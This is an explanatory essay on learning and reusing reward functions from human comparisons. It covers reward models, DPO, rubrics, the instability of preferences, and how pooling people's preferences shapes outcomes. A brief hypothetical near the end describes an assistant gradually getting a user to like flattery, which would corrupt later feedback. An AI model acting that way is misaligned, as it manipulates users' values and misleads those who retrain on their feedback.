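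Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the recipe of a good reward model, meaning its data and training settings, and apply it to their own language model. In this setting, the comparisons are easier to reuse than the function, and training a new reward model on existing comparisons takes relatively little compute. Each pass through the data for an 8-billion-parameter reward model took 64 GPU-hours, while the PPO run that used the model took 768 (two days on 16 GPUs).

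But old comparisons may not cover the kinds of replies a much better policy produces. Malik and colleagues cite work by Yuntao Bai and colleagues in 2022 and by the developers of Llama 3 in 2024 to show that a reward model can be retrained as the policy improves.

### A changed environment

Reward functions for robots can fail in another way, because people's answers may reflect the layout of the environment as well as what they value. Suppose a robot moves around the edge of a small grid whose centre is solid:

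```
1  2  3
8  ■  4
7  6  5
```

It starts on square 1 and has to reach square 6, and each step gives a reward of −1. A wall between squares 7 and 6 blocks the shorter route, so the best route is 1–2–3–4–5–6, with a total reward of −5.

A person compares a clip in which the robot moves from 1 to 3 with one in which it moves from 1 to 7. Each clip has two steps, so the rewards total −2 in both. The usual method assumes that people judge a clip by this total, so it predicts that they will choose each clip half the time. But someone who knows about the wall will prefer the first clip, because it brings the robot closer to the goal.

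Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, study what happens when people judge this way. In their model, people judge a clip by how much it loses compared with the best possible behaviour. The first clip loses nothing, while the second loses 4 because the robot has used two steps and needs two more to get back. Knox and colleagues had earlier found that this model fits real people's answers better than one based on total reward.

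If the usual method learns from such answers, the function it calls a reward is really the "optimal advantage", which measures how much worse a step is than the best available one. Let V be the highest total reward the robot can still collect from a square. Then

advantage = reward for the step + V(next square) − V(current square)

V is −5 at square 1, −4 at square 2 and −6 at square 8. Moving from 1 to 2 therefore has an advantage of −1 − 4 + 5 = 0, and moving from 1 to 8 has an advantage of −1 − 6 + 5 = −2. On this map, every clockwise step towards the goal scores 0 and every step back scores −2.

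The mistake does no harm while the wall stays in place. Knox and colleagues prove that using the exact advantage as a reward leaves the best policies unchanged. It can also speed up learning, because each step's score already shows whether that step is good.

With the wall removed, the route 1–8–7–6 takes only three steps, so its true total is −3 and it is now the best. The learned function still gives the old route a total of 0. It gives the new route −4 for the first two steps, plus its score for the step from 7 to 6. The robot will take the new route only if that score is above 4.

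The formula would give that step a score of −1 + 0 + 7 = 6, which is enough. But the wall made the step impossible, so it never appeared in a clip, and every step in the clips scored 0 or −2. Nothing in those clips would lead a neural network to predict 6, so the robot will probably keep taking the long way round. More comparisons on the old map wouldn't help, because the step can't appear in them either.

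*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a general account of this ambiguity. Several reward functions can fit equally well even with unlimited data. This is harmless if they all lead to the same result in the intended use. In the example, every score for the blocked step fits the comparisons and leads to the same policy while the wall is there, but the scores lead to different policies once the wall is gone.

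Chance can hide errors in a similar way. Suppose an action leads to outcome X or outcome Y with equal probability, and each is worth 1. A function that scores X at 3 and Y at −1 gets the average right, so comparisons of average results would not reveal the error. If X later becomes 90% likely, the function will value the action at 2.6, although the action is still worth 1.

Comparing clips of equal length also leaves a constant undetermined, because adding 3 to every step's score changes both totals by the same amount. In the grid, steps forward would then score 3 and steps back 1. If rewards end when the robot reaches the goal, it can collect more by pacing back and forth forever than by finishing. Knox and colleagues identify such loops as the main danger of mistaking advantage for reward, and the loops can cause problems even on the old map.

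One remedy is to compare whole routes that start in the same place and run to the end. People should then give the same answers whether they judge by total reward or by lost opportunity, as long as the result of each move is certain. If the function also depends on a general feature, such as the number of steps, training can produce a penalty of 1 per step that applies to any map. However, whole routes take longer to watch than two-second clips.

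The same thing could happen with a language model. Suppose labellers prefer replies that ask the user to paste in a document, because the assistant can't open files. If the assistant later gains that ability, the old reward model may still favour asking, although what people want from the assistant hasn't changed.

### Training the policy directly on comparisons

A developer who needs only one policy may not need a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) trains the language model on the comparisons themselves. It starts from the same goal as the usual method, a high average score with a penalty of strength b for moving away from the original model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the steps. For any reward function r, the policy that best meets this goal is

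π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/b) / Z(x)

where π₀ is the original model's probability of reply y to prompt x, and Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for r gives

r(x, y) = b · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) + b · log Z(x)

The last term is constant for each prompt, so it cancels when we compare two replies. The rest is the implicit reward, which measures how much more likely the reply has become. Training adjusts the policy so that these rewards fit the recorded choices under the Bradley-Terry model.

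For example, let b = 1, and suppose training has made reply A twice as likely as before and reply B half as likely. Their implicit rewards are 0.69 and −0.69. The gap of 1.39 predicts that people choose A 80% of the time. If people choose A more often, further training will widen the gap.

The implicit reward can score any reply, so it could in principle serve as a reusable utility function. Razin and colleagues compared it with explicit reward models that were built from the same language models and trained on the same data. The table shows the percentage of pairs that each type of reward model ranked correctly, averaged over six language models.

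| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Chat from the same source | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| General chat | The same chat, paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| General chat | Mathematics and programming | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from the same source | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another source | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Mathematics | Chat and programming | 50.5 | 51.7 |

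The implicit reward was worse whenever the wording changed but the meaning stayed similar. In a simpler experiment that shows this more clearly, Razin and colleagues trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer replies that agree with a statement over replies that disagree, using four handwritten replies of each kind. Both types ranked the original replies perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still perfect, but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time, so they usually preferred the replies that disagreed.

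Razin and colleagues explain the difference by looking at one small training step on a preferred reply y⁺ and a rejected reply y⁻. If the hidden representations stay fixed, the step changes the explicit score of another reply y in proportion to

h(y) · ( h(y⁺) − h(y⁻) )

A paraphrase of y⁺ usually has a similar hidden representation, so its score rises too. The implicit reward instead depends on the probabilities of particular tokens, the pieces of words a language model writes. Making "yes" more likely can make "certainly" less likely in the same position, even though the two words mean the same thing.

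A model doesn't need to be able to write good answers for its implicit reward to recognise them. Razin and colleagues tested this with a puzzle that asks for a closed route through every point of a network. The implicit reward distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time, although the same model never produced a correct route. This result counts against the alternative explanation that the implicit reward has a harder task because its model must learn to write good replies as well as recognise them.

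The explicit models weren't always better. After training on chat, the implicit reward was almost 10 points more accurate than the explicit models on mathematics and programming, so reliance on wording explains only part of how the two types generalise. Razin and colleagues leave the reason for this result to future work.

The main argument for the direct method is its simplicity, since it needs no separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It can also produce a policy that is just as good. In tests by Malik and colleagues, a version of Tulu trained with the direct method scored 60.3, while PPO with the nine matching reward models scored 59.5 to 60.7. The PPO scores are slightly inflated because Malik and colleagues reported the best version from each run.

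A separate reward function may bring little benefit for a single policy. It is more useful for choosing among several replies, filtering training data or scoring another system's output. The direct method can also do these things, but the developer must keep both the trained model and the original one to calculate the implicit reward.

### Written criteria

Much of the work on reward models in 2026 adds written criteria, often called rubrics. For a medical question, the criteria might be that the reply gives the correct dose, mentions side effects, and uses plain language. A language model then judges the reply against each criterion. People can read and correct these criteria, which they can't do with a neural network's weights. If an assistant learns to open files, for example, its designer can delete a criterion that favours asking the user to paste in their contents.

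But a list of criteria doesn't show how much each one counts. If one reply gives the correct dose in difficult language and another gives a slightly wrong dose in plain language, someone still has to decide which is better. Comparisons can supply this information, and many of the new methods still rely on them.

*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trains one model to write criteria for each prompt and another to apply them. Both earn reward when the second model's judgment matches the recorded choice between two replies. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), which covers image generation, turns recorded preferences into criteria and checks that the criteria reproduce those preferences. *C2* (2026) uses 5,000 comparisons to create both helpful and misleading criteria for training. Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model,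 averaged 78.5% accuracy when trained this way, as high as a judge that used criteria from a model four times as large.

*EnGRICH* (2026) trains on 60,000 comparisons, 12,000 of which include a person's written critique. A critique can show why someone preferred a reply, which the choice alone does not. Someone who picks the longer of two replies may like its detail or may have noticed an error in the shorter one, and these reasons lead to different predictions about whether that person will prefer the next long reply.

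Other methods rely less on comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) has several leading language models score replies on each criterion, then trains a smaller reward model to reproduce the median scores. This saves human effort, but the reward model learns the judgments of the models that did the scoring, as happens with comparisons made by GPT-4o.

Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, use recorded preferences only to filter the output of a teacher model, which doesn't see them. They object to the common practice of writing criteria after seeing the candidate replies, because such criteria may not apply well to other replies. Their method was more accurate on average than criteria-based models that compare two replies at a time, and it led to better policies. But when they used reinforcement learning to improve the model that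 writes the criteria, it predicted preferences more accurately while its criteria became less faithful. They also found that a more accurate reward model didn't always produce a better policy.

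## Whether people's preferences stay the same when the options change

In the examples so far, people's values stayed fixed and only the learned function was wrong. Reusing the function also requires each person to rank A and B the same way regardless of the other options, the form of the question, and when it is asked. If someone picks A over B when only those two are available but picks B when C is added, no function that gives each profile a single score can match both choices.

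### Luce's choice axiom and the two buses

In 1959, the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed that the relative chances of choosing two options don't depend on the other options. His choice axiom leads to a formula in which every option x has a positive strength v(x), and a person choosing from a set S picks x with probability

P(x from S) = v(x) / (total of v over all options in S)

If v is e raised to the power of the option's utility, the formula for two options is the Bradley-Terry model. Economists call the version for any number of options multinomial logit.

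Suppose half of a town's commuters drive and half take a red bus, so the car and the bus have equal strength. The bus company then adds a blue bus that differs only in color. It has the same strength as the red one, so the formula predicts that a third of commuters will choose each option. But a new bus color gives drivers no reason to switch, so it is more plausible that half will still drive and a quarter will take each bus.

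In the plausible version, nobody's ranking has changed. The formula fails because it treats the random part of each option's appeal as independent, so the buses get two chances to beat the car instead of one. *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* (Huber, Payne and Puto, 1982) cites a 1978 model by Jerry Hausman and David Wise that corrects this by allowing the random parts to be correlated for similar options.

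The fault doesn't harm a system that only picks the option with the highest utility, because a duplicate scores the same as the original. But it can distort the utilities themselves if people choose from more than two options. If half of commuters take the car and a quarter take each of two identical buses, fitting the formula to those shares makes the car twice as strong as either bus, a utility gap of 0.69. Yet commuters split evenly between the car and a single bus. The same could happen if labellers pick the best of several replies and two are nearly identical.

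Asking about pairs avoids that problem, but a related one arises when a single Bradley-Terry scale is fitted to a whole group. Suppose beer T costs $1.80 a six-pack and is rated 50 for quality, C costs $2.60 and is rated 70, and D costs $1.80 and is rated 40. Everyone prefers T to D. Half of all drinkers care mostly about price and prefer T to C, and the other half prefer C. The scale must place D far below T, and C level with T, so it predicts that almost everyone prefers C to D. But many of the drinkers who care about price would rather have D. Here too, every drinker can have a stable ranking, and fitting a separate function to each person removes the contradiction.

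### Decoys

A change in shares must violate a weaker condition, called regularity, to prove that rankings have changed. Regularity means that adding an option never makes an existing option more popular. Any group with fixed rankings satisfies it, because anyone who would choose T from T, C and D would also choose T from just T and C. The plausible version of the bus example satisfies it too. As late as 1977, Luce wrote that regularity was the only general property of choice probabilities that no experiment had refuted.

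Huber and colleagues refuted it with options like D, which is worse than T but not worse than C in every respect. They asked 153 business students to choose among cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, photographic films and television sets, and described each option with two numbers. Each choice included a target, a competitor and a decoy, like T, C and D, and some of the students later repeated the task without the decoys. Almost nobody chose the decoy, but its presence raised the target's share in 18 of 24 cases, by 9.2 percentage points on average. The share of one car rose from 44% to 66%. The average effect ranged from 2 points for lotteries to 16 for television sets.

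Those figures compare whole groups, so they don't show how many people changed their own choice. Huber and colleagues tested this more directly by having 93 students choose again two weeks later with the decoys removed. Excluding the few choices of a decoy leaves 541 pairs of answers. The student made the same choice both times in 432 pairs, picked the target only when the decoy was there in 69, and picked it only when the decoy was absent in 40. So about 20% of choices changed, and the net shift toward the target when the decoy was there was 29 choices, or about 5%. Huber and colleagues suspect that students remembered their earlier answers, which would have hidden part of the effect.

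One explanation is that the decoy changes how large a difference in quality looks. Without D, the quality ratings run from 50 to 70, so C's lead of 20 points covers the whole range. Adding D stretches the range to 30 points, so the same lead covers only two thirds of it. People would then be making the same mistake as an analyst who resets the scales to fit the available options but keeps the old weights. However, a decoy rated 30, which stretches the range further, had no larger effect, so this can't be the whole explanation.

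Researchers now call this the attraction effect, and it has appeared in many later experiments. Mishra, Umesh and Stem (1993), in *Antecedents of the Attraction Effect*, studied it with beer, cars and television sets and traced much of the variation in its size to seven factors, including how well people knew the product and how similar the decoy seemed to the target. Other researchers have found the reverse, a repulsion effect in which the decoy helps the competitor. In 2014, Shane Frederick and colleagues reported that the attraction effect usually disappeared when people tasted a drink or saw a photograph instead of reading numbers.

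The heart study described policies with tables of numbers, the format in which decoys seem to work best, but each question offered only two policies, so there was no room for a decoy. If a function learned from such pairs is used to score a longer list, a decoy in that list will not change the scores of the other options. The option it scores highest may therefore differ from the one the person would pick. This seems to be an advantage, since adding a cheap beer of poor quality gives nobody a reason to prefer T to C.

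Sometimes the other options give people a reason to change their preference. Huber and colleagues repeat Ruth Corbin and Anthony Marley's example of a woman in a small town who likes a hat less if the shop has a second one, because a neighbour might buy it. Her values can still be stable, but the hat's profile has to include whether anyone else can buy the same one.

### Choosing and pricing

Some people rank two options differently depending on whether they choose between them or put a price on each. For example, a 90% chance of winning $10 and a 30% chance of winning $30 are both worth $9 on average. Many people choose the first bet when they can have only one, but ask for more money to give up the second.

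In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic had 173 students choose between a safer and a riskier bet in several pairs, and later name a selling price for each bet. For 127 of the students, the riskier bet got the higher price in every pair where they had chosen the safer one. A common explanation is that people who set a price start from the amount they could win and don't adjust enough for the odds. In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to eliminate the effect by using real money, but it persisted.

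The reversal matters for any method that combines choices with prices, such as Whitfill and Slocum's, in which labellers said how much they would pay for a better reply. If choices and prices rank the replies differently, the designer has to decide which ranking to trust, and more data of either kind won't settle the question.

### The same question over two weeks

Unlike the decoy and pricing experiments, which changed the choice or the question, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people answer the same question about the same choice differently on different days. Participants chose online which of two patients should get a kidney, making 60 comparisons per session in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six comparisons appeared in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their attributes shuffled to make the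 repetition harder to notice. The analysis includes only people who gave at least 300 answers, which was 19 of the 30 recruited for the first study and 52 of the 82 recruited for the second.

Stability is the share of times a person gave their more common answer to a repeated question. In the second study, it averaged at least 99% for three easy comparisons and 86% to 88% for three controversial ones. In one of the controversial comparisons, patient A would gain 10 years of life, had one elderly dependent and had waited five years. Patient B would gain 20 years, had no dependents and had waited three. The patients also differed in weight and in how much they could work afterwards. The answers split 53% to 47%, and average stability was 86%. Someone who flipped a coin at each of 20 repetitions would average about 59%, so most people had a definite leaning. But a person who gives their usual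 answer 86% of the time will give different answers on two separate days about 24% of the time.

Most of this instability looks like noise around a fixed utility function. Boerstler and colleagues scored patients using weights fitted to each person's answers, and found that answers were less stable when the two patients had similar scores, as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. People also took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice, so they weren't being careless.

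Boerstler and colleagues also looked for changes in the weights themselves by fitting a separate model to each session and comparing the models' predictions over all 5.76 million possible pairs in the second study. Linear models from two sessions of the same person agreed on 83% of pairs on average, compared with 78% for models of different people. Models fitted to a computer program that always followed the same rules without error agreed on 89%, so limited data explain much of the disagreement. A person with constant weights who made occasional errors would also fall below 89%. The remaining gap, which the researchers take as evidence that people changed how they decided, could therefore come from errors instead.

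The result is a problem for cutting methods, which ask the person to compare options they value almost equally. Boerstler and colleagues point out that the answers to these comparisons are informative but also the least stable.

*Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024) proposes sampling people's views on kidney allocation repeatedly to separate deeply held views from fleeting ones. This works only if the views don't change between samples. The participants had no personal stake in kidney allocation, and two weeks is too short to show how illness or a new job might change someone's values.

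### Forecasting the use of a new railway

The best-known test of whether preferences carry over to a new option took place around San Francisco in the 1970s. Before the Bay Area Rapid Transit railway (BART) was in service, the economist Daniel McFadden and his team surveyed commuters and used their existing choices to forecast how many would take the train. *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models* (McFadden, 2002) reports that the team forecast 6.3% of work trips, and the actual share in 1975 was 6.2%. The official forecast had been about 15%.

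The method scored each way of travelling by cost, travel time, waiting time and other features. *A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test of Disaggregate Travel Demand Models* (Train, 1977) describes a model fitted to 771 workers who drove alone, shared a car or took a bus. In that model, a minute of walking was as bad as 2.7 minutes on board a bus. The team then used the same weights to score BART from its times and costs, and used the multinomial logit formula to turn the scores into predicted shares of travellers. This step relied on Luce's axiom, which allowed the team to add an option to the model without having seen anyone choose it.

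Train's tables show that the forecast was less accurate than the famous figures suggest. With every way of reaching a station included, the model predicted a 12.3% share for BART, nearly double the actual 6.8%. It predicted that 7.5% of commuters would walk to BART, but only 0.6% did, or four people in the sample. When Train removed those four people and the option of walking to BART, the recalculated shares matched the ones McFadden published.

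| Way of getting to work | Predicted, all options | Actual | Predicted, without walking to BART | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving alone | 53.2% | 59.5% | 55.8% | 59.9% |
| Sharing a car | 21.0% | 21.6% | 22.9% | 21.7% |
| Bus | 13.6% | 12.1% | 14.9% | 12.2% |
| BART | 12.3% | 6.8% | 6.3% | 6.2% |

Even the close match was partly luck. The remaining sample had only about 39 BART users, so the actual share is uncertain by almost two percentage points either way. *Demand modeling forecasting and counterfactuals part I* quotes McFadden as saying in 2001 that the team was lucky to be so accurate. He also writes that they were partly "right for the wrong reasons", because they overestimated both bus use and people's willingness to walk to public transport.

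Train looked for the cause of the errors. If it were the same as in the bus example, models that group similar kinds of transport should have fixed them. The original model overpredicted total use of public transport by 37%, and the two grouped models still overpredicted it by 35% and 22%, so Luce's axiom was at most part of the problem. Train also found no significant difference between how people valued time on BART and time on buses, but with so few BART users, Train could have detected only a large difference. Something the model hadn't measured made walking to BART unattractive. The walking times to bus stops also seemed too short, because they came from a planned network with more bus lines than actually existed.

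So the weights may have carried over fairly well while the descriptions of the new options were wrong. Two later studies support this reading. McCarthy (1982) found that the weights from a model fitted before BART opened still applied afterwards, and that the model predicted well once it was updated to account for BART. In *How Well Do Structural Demand Models Work?*, Pathak and Shi tested forecasts of which schools families would choose. The forecasts had mixed success, mainly because of errors in predicting who would apply. When given the actual applicants' characteristics, the choice models predicted better than a simpler method, and refitting them to the new choices didn't significantly improve their predictions.

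All these tests measure the share of a population that chooses each option. If equal numbers of people switch from bus to car and from car to bus, the shares stay the same even though individuals' choices have changed, so a value function for one person has to be tested separately.

### Are there stable values to learn?

Slovic came to argue that people often have no stored ranking to report, and that they construct a preference when asked, using whatever the question makes prominent. This would explain why decoys and prices have consistent effects. Asking the same question many times averages out random errors, but it doesn't remove a decoy's bias towards the target.

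*Constructive Alignment* (2026) applies this view to AI systems that people use every day. It argues that interaction helps form preferences, and that people have preferences at several levels and over different periods. Someone may want to watch another video tonight but also want to spend fewer evenings watching videos. A function learned from tonight's choices would miss the longer-term aim. Measuring how well preferences are satisfied also can't distinguish a system that respects what people want from one that changes their preferences to make them easier to satisfy.

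Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object to treating preferences as the foundation of alignment, partly because some values may have no common measure. Philosophers test for this by slightly improving one option. Suppose a person can't choose between policies A and B. If the two were exactly tied, any improvement to A should make the person prefer A. If the person still can't choose, A and B may lack a common measure, but a defender of utility functions can reply that they are nearly tied and the person's judgment has limited precision, like the tolerance δ in the heart study.

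The reply can be tested. If "too close to call" means a utility gap of at most δ, a person can't be undecided both before and after an improvement worth more than 2δ. With δ = 0.05 and the average weights from the heart study, that limit is about 4.6 years of life per heart. No utility function with that tolerance can represent the preferences of someone who remains undecided after a ten-year improvement. A larger tolerance could accommodate those preferences, but the function would then settle fewer decisions.

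A stable value function could approximate people's choices even if they don't have a complete ranking in their heads. McFadden accepts that context affects people's perceptions, but argues that they learn rules that protect them from the worst mistakes. His example is a map of the Bordeaux wine region on which an optical illusion makes one village look closer than another. Travellers who add up the distances before setting out aren't fooled, so a model that assumes they want the shorter trip will be roughly right. The kidney answers give this argument some support, since people almost never changed their minds about the easy cases. They wavered when two patients had similar scores, where a wrong choice matters least by the person's own standards.

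That defence is stronger for a person's own purchases than for decisions about others. Boerstler and colleagues note that the person deciding may be indifferent between two patients, but the patients still care which of them is chosen. A function that captures 86% of someone's answers could be good enough for recommending films but not for deciding who gets a kidney.

### When to ask again

If values are roughly stable, a designer can keep the function and look for signs that it no longer fits. New questions are worthwhile when an option has features that earlier profiles lacked, as BART did, or when the best two options have similar scores and the stakes are high. Repeating some old questions can reveal a change in the person. Someone who normally gives the same answer 90% of the time should change about two answers out of 20. If the changes are independent, six or more would happen by chance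 only about 1% of the time, so that many would be a good reason to learn the weights again.

If people construct their values as they answer, there is less reason to rely on a stored value function, and the designer should ask again shortly before each important decision. Repeating a question in the same form would reproduce its bias, so it would be better to vary the form, for example by asking for both a choice and a price. The designer should also show people where their answers conflict and let them decide which to keep. Their final answer may still depend on the discussion, but they will have seen the alternatives.

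Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would also change what people are asked about. They propose that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social role and negotiated by the people affected. A hospital system whose role changed, for example from advising doctors to making allocations itself, would then need a new consultation even if nobody's preferences between outcomes had changed.

Asking people for new comparisons is least reliable when the system has influenced them. Suppose an assistant gradually gets a user to like flattery. The user's new comparisons would then favour flattering replies, and retraining on them would treat the assistant's influence as the user's own values. Keeping the earlier answers with their dates would reveal the change but not its cause, because people also change their minds for good reasons. Comparing the user with similar people who hadn't used the assistant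 would help show whether the assistant was responsible.

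## Combining the functions of many people

An organ allocation policy affects thousands of people who want different things, but an optimiser can maximise only one objective. A designer can learn a utility function for each person and combine the functions, as the heart study did by averaging 26 weight vectors. Or the designer can pool everyone's comparisons and fit one function, which is how developers usually train reward models. The two methods can rank the same options differently, even with unlimited data and stable preferences.

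### Averaging the weights

If N people have linear utilities with weight vectors w₁ to w_N, and w̄ is the average of those vectors, the average utility of a profile x is

(w₁·x + … + w_N·x) / N = w̄·x

The option that scores highest under the average weights therefore has the highest average utility, whatever the option set. Zilberstein and colleagues give this as a reason for averaging, though they call averaging one of many possible methods. If each person's estimated weights are within ε of the true ones, the average is also within ε of the true average. If everyone prefers x to y, every wᵢ·(x − y) is positive, so x also scores higher than y under the average weights.

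Averaging people's weights is difficult because multiplying all of one person's weights by 10 changes none of their answers but gives them ten times the influence. Making the weights sum to 1 is a harmless convention for a single person, but in a group it determines how much each person counts.

Suppose Ann cares only about objective 1 and Ben weighs objectives 1 and 2 equally. They must choose between x = (0.7, 0.2) and y = (0.5, 0.75). The table shows their utilities when each person's weights sum to 1 and when each person's weight vector has length 1.

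| | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| Ann, both conventions | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Ben, weights sum to 1 | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| Average, weights sum to 1 | **0.58** | 0.56 |
| Ben, length 1 | 0.64 | 0.88 |
| Average, length 1 | 0.67 | **0.69** |

The winner changes even though Ann and Ben would answer every question the same way under both conventions. Setting the length to 1 gives more influence to people who care about several things. With six objectives, someone who weighs them all equally gets a total weight of 2.45, while someone who cares about only one gets 1.

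Making the weights sum to 1 also assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake between the bottom and the top of the scales, because it gives everyone a utility of 0 when every objective is at the bottom and 1 when every objective is at the top. The designer's choice of scales therefore affects how much each person's preferences count. Suppose two people have weights of (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), which average to (0.5, 0.5). If the designer halves the range of objective 1 and makes each person's converted weights sum to 1 again, the new average is equivalent to (0.56, 0.44) on the old scales. The person who cares more about objective 1 has gained influence, even though neither person's preferences have changed.

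Collecting more comparisons can't determine how much each person should count, because comparisons show only how each person ranks the options. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting procedure can meet several basic requirements for efficiency and fairness at once. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* cites a 1977 result by Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers that traces this impossibility to the assumption that utilities can't be compared between people. Averaging utilities avoids the impossibility by comparing them between people, but how to compare them is an ethical judgment.

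### Learning how to weigh people's utilities

Even with comparable utilities, the average isn't the only reasonable objective. If one policy gives two people utilities of 3 and 0 and another gives them 1 each, the first has the higher average, but the second is better for whoever is worse off. Pardeshi, Shapira and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, show how to learn a policymaker's view on this from their choices. They assume that the policymaker maximises a power mean, which for equally weighted people is

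M = ( (u₁^p + … + u_N^p) / N )^(1/p)

When p = 1, the formula gives the average utility. As p falls, people with low utilities count for more. At p = 0, the formula becomes the geometric mean, which ranks policies by the product of everyone's utilities. As p approaches negative infinity, only the worst-off person's utility matters.

Each choice narrows the range of p, much as a comparison narrows the range of a person's weights. Someone who prefers utilities of (2, 2) to (4, 1) has a p below 0, and the opposite preference implies a p above 0. A choice between (4, 4) and (9, 1) splits the range at 0.5. Pardeshi and colleagues prove that if the policymaker's weight on each person is known, the number of comparisons needed to predict new choices grows with the logarithm of the number of people. If the weights are unknown, it grows slightly faster than the number of people.

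One advantage of the product is that each person's multiplier doesn't affect which option wins. Multiplying Ben's utilities by 1.41 multiplies the product for both x and y by 1.41, so x wins under both conventions in the table. But the product depends on where each person's zero is, so comparing people still requires a judgment, now about zeros instead of multipliers. A learned p also reproduces the policymaker's idea of fairness, which the people affected may not share.

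### Virtual democracy

A designer can also keep the individual functions and let them vote on each decision, which is called virtual democracy. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea to dilemmas that a self-driving car might face. Each person compares some pairs of outcomes, a program learns a model of that person's preferences, and the models vote on options the person has never seen. If each model submits a ranking, everyone has the same say and nobody has to compare utilities between people, but a ranking doesn't show how strongly someone feels.

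The data came from 1.3 million visitors to the Moral Machine website, who made over 18 million choices about whom a car with failed brakes should spare. A car would have too little time to let 1.3 million models vote, so Noothigattu and colleagues averaged the models' weights into one summary model beforehand. They then compared its choices with the results of votes by the individual models, estimated by sampling. The two agreed in 98.2% of cases with two options and 95.1% of cases with ten. This suggests that averaging usually leads to the same choice as voting, but it doesn't show that either method chose what the people would have chosen.

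The averaging also gave some people more influence than others. Noothigattu and colleagues fitted Thurstone's model with a fixed amount of noise, so people who answered more consistently got larger weights and therefore more influence on the average. With 23 features and only about 14 answers per person, some set of weights will often agree with all of a person's answers. The answers then don't determine the size of the weights, so that person's influence depends on the details of the fitting program.

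### What a pooled fit computes

Fitting one Bradley-Terry model to everyone's answers also combines their preferences, but less visibly. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that the fitted scores rank options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by the average share of people who prefer it to each of the other options. The proof assumes that data is unlimited, that every pair is compared equally often, and that each option has a separate score.

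*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short version of the proof. If the model predicts that an option wins less often than it does, raising the option's score improves the fit. So at the best fit, each option's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. Options with higher scores have higher predicted win rates, so they also have higher actual win rates.

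Suppose three people rank the options A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. The pooled fit gives A a score of 0, B a score of 0.31 and C a score of −1.24.

| Comparison | Share who prefer the first option | Share predicted by the fit |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 60% | 42% |
| A or C | 60% | 78% |
| B or C | 100% | 82% |

The predictions are wrong for every pair, but they match each option's average win rate, which is 60% for A, 70% for B and 20% for C. B therefore comes first, although most people prefer A to B. If the designer leaves C out of the data, only the comparison between A and B remains, and A comes first because 60% of people prefer it.

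No one's preferences change in this example, unlike those of the students who saw decoys. Including C helps B because everyone prefers B to C, while only three of the five people prefer A to C. The ranking also depends on how often C appears. If A and B are equally common, A ranks first when C makes up less than a fifth of the options drawn for comparison, and B ranks first when C makes up more.

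The pooled function's ranking of A and B depends partly on which other options were in the survey, which is a serious problem for reuse. If C becomes unavailable after the designer fits the function, the function still ranks B above A, but a new vote among five individual models would favor A by three to two.

With language models, the mix of options can be especially arbitrary because a model may write many versions of the same answer. Adding paraphrases of C could push C's share above a fifth and reverse the order of A and B. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) proves that adding near-copies can substantially change the scores from the standard fit. According to *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026), giving the comparisons suitable weights can fix this problem.

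B is still a defensible winner because it is nobody's last choice, while A is the last choice of two people. Halpern and colleagues explain that Borda count favours widely acceptable options, and that critics think it favours bland ones. People can also gain by lying about their preferences under Borda count. If the three people who like A best claimed to prefer C to B, the average win rates would be 60% for A, 40% for B and 50% for C, so A would win. Averaging weights has a similar weakness, since people can exaggerate how much they care about their favourite objective.

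When options are scored by their attributes, a model fitted to everyone's pooled comparisons can rank one option above another that everyone prefers. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, show that a pooled linear fit can break basic rules of fair voting, including the rule that an option everyone prefers to another should rank higher. Averaging individual weights always satisfies that rule. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that the proof uses two almost identical options, so ranking them wrongly does little harm, but linear weights that get a small difference wrong also get larger differences in the same direction wrong. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) offers a way of fitting linear weights that breaks these rules less often than the Bradley-Terry fit.

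### How much average utility a pooled fit can lose

Even with only two options, a pooled fit can favour the one with lower average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant that helps students apply to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of US aid for low-income students. Suppose the information has a utility of 10 for the 20% who need it and −1 for everyone else. Including it raises average utility by 1.2, but 80% of users prefer replies without it, so the pooled fit scores those replies higher. They prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from anonymous comparisons alone. They also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

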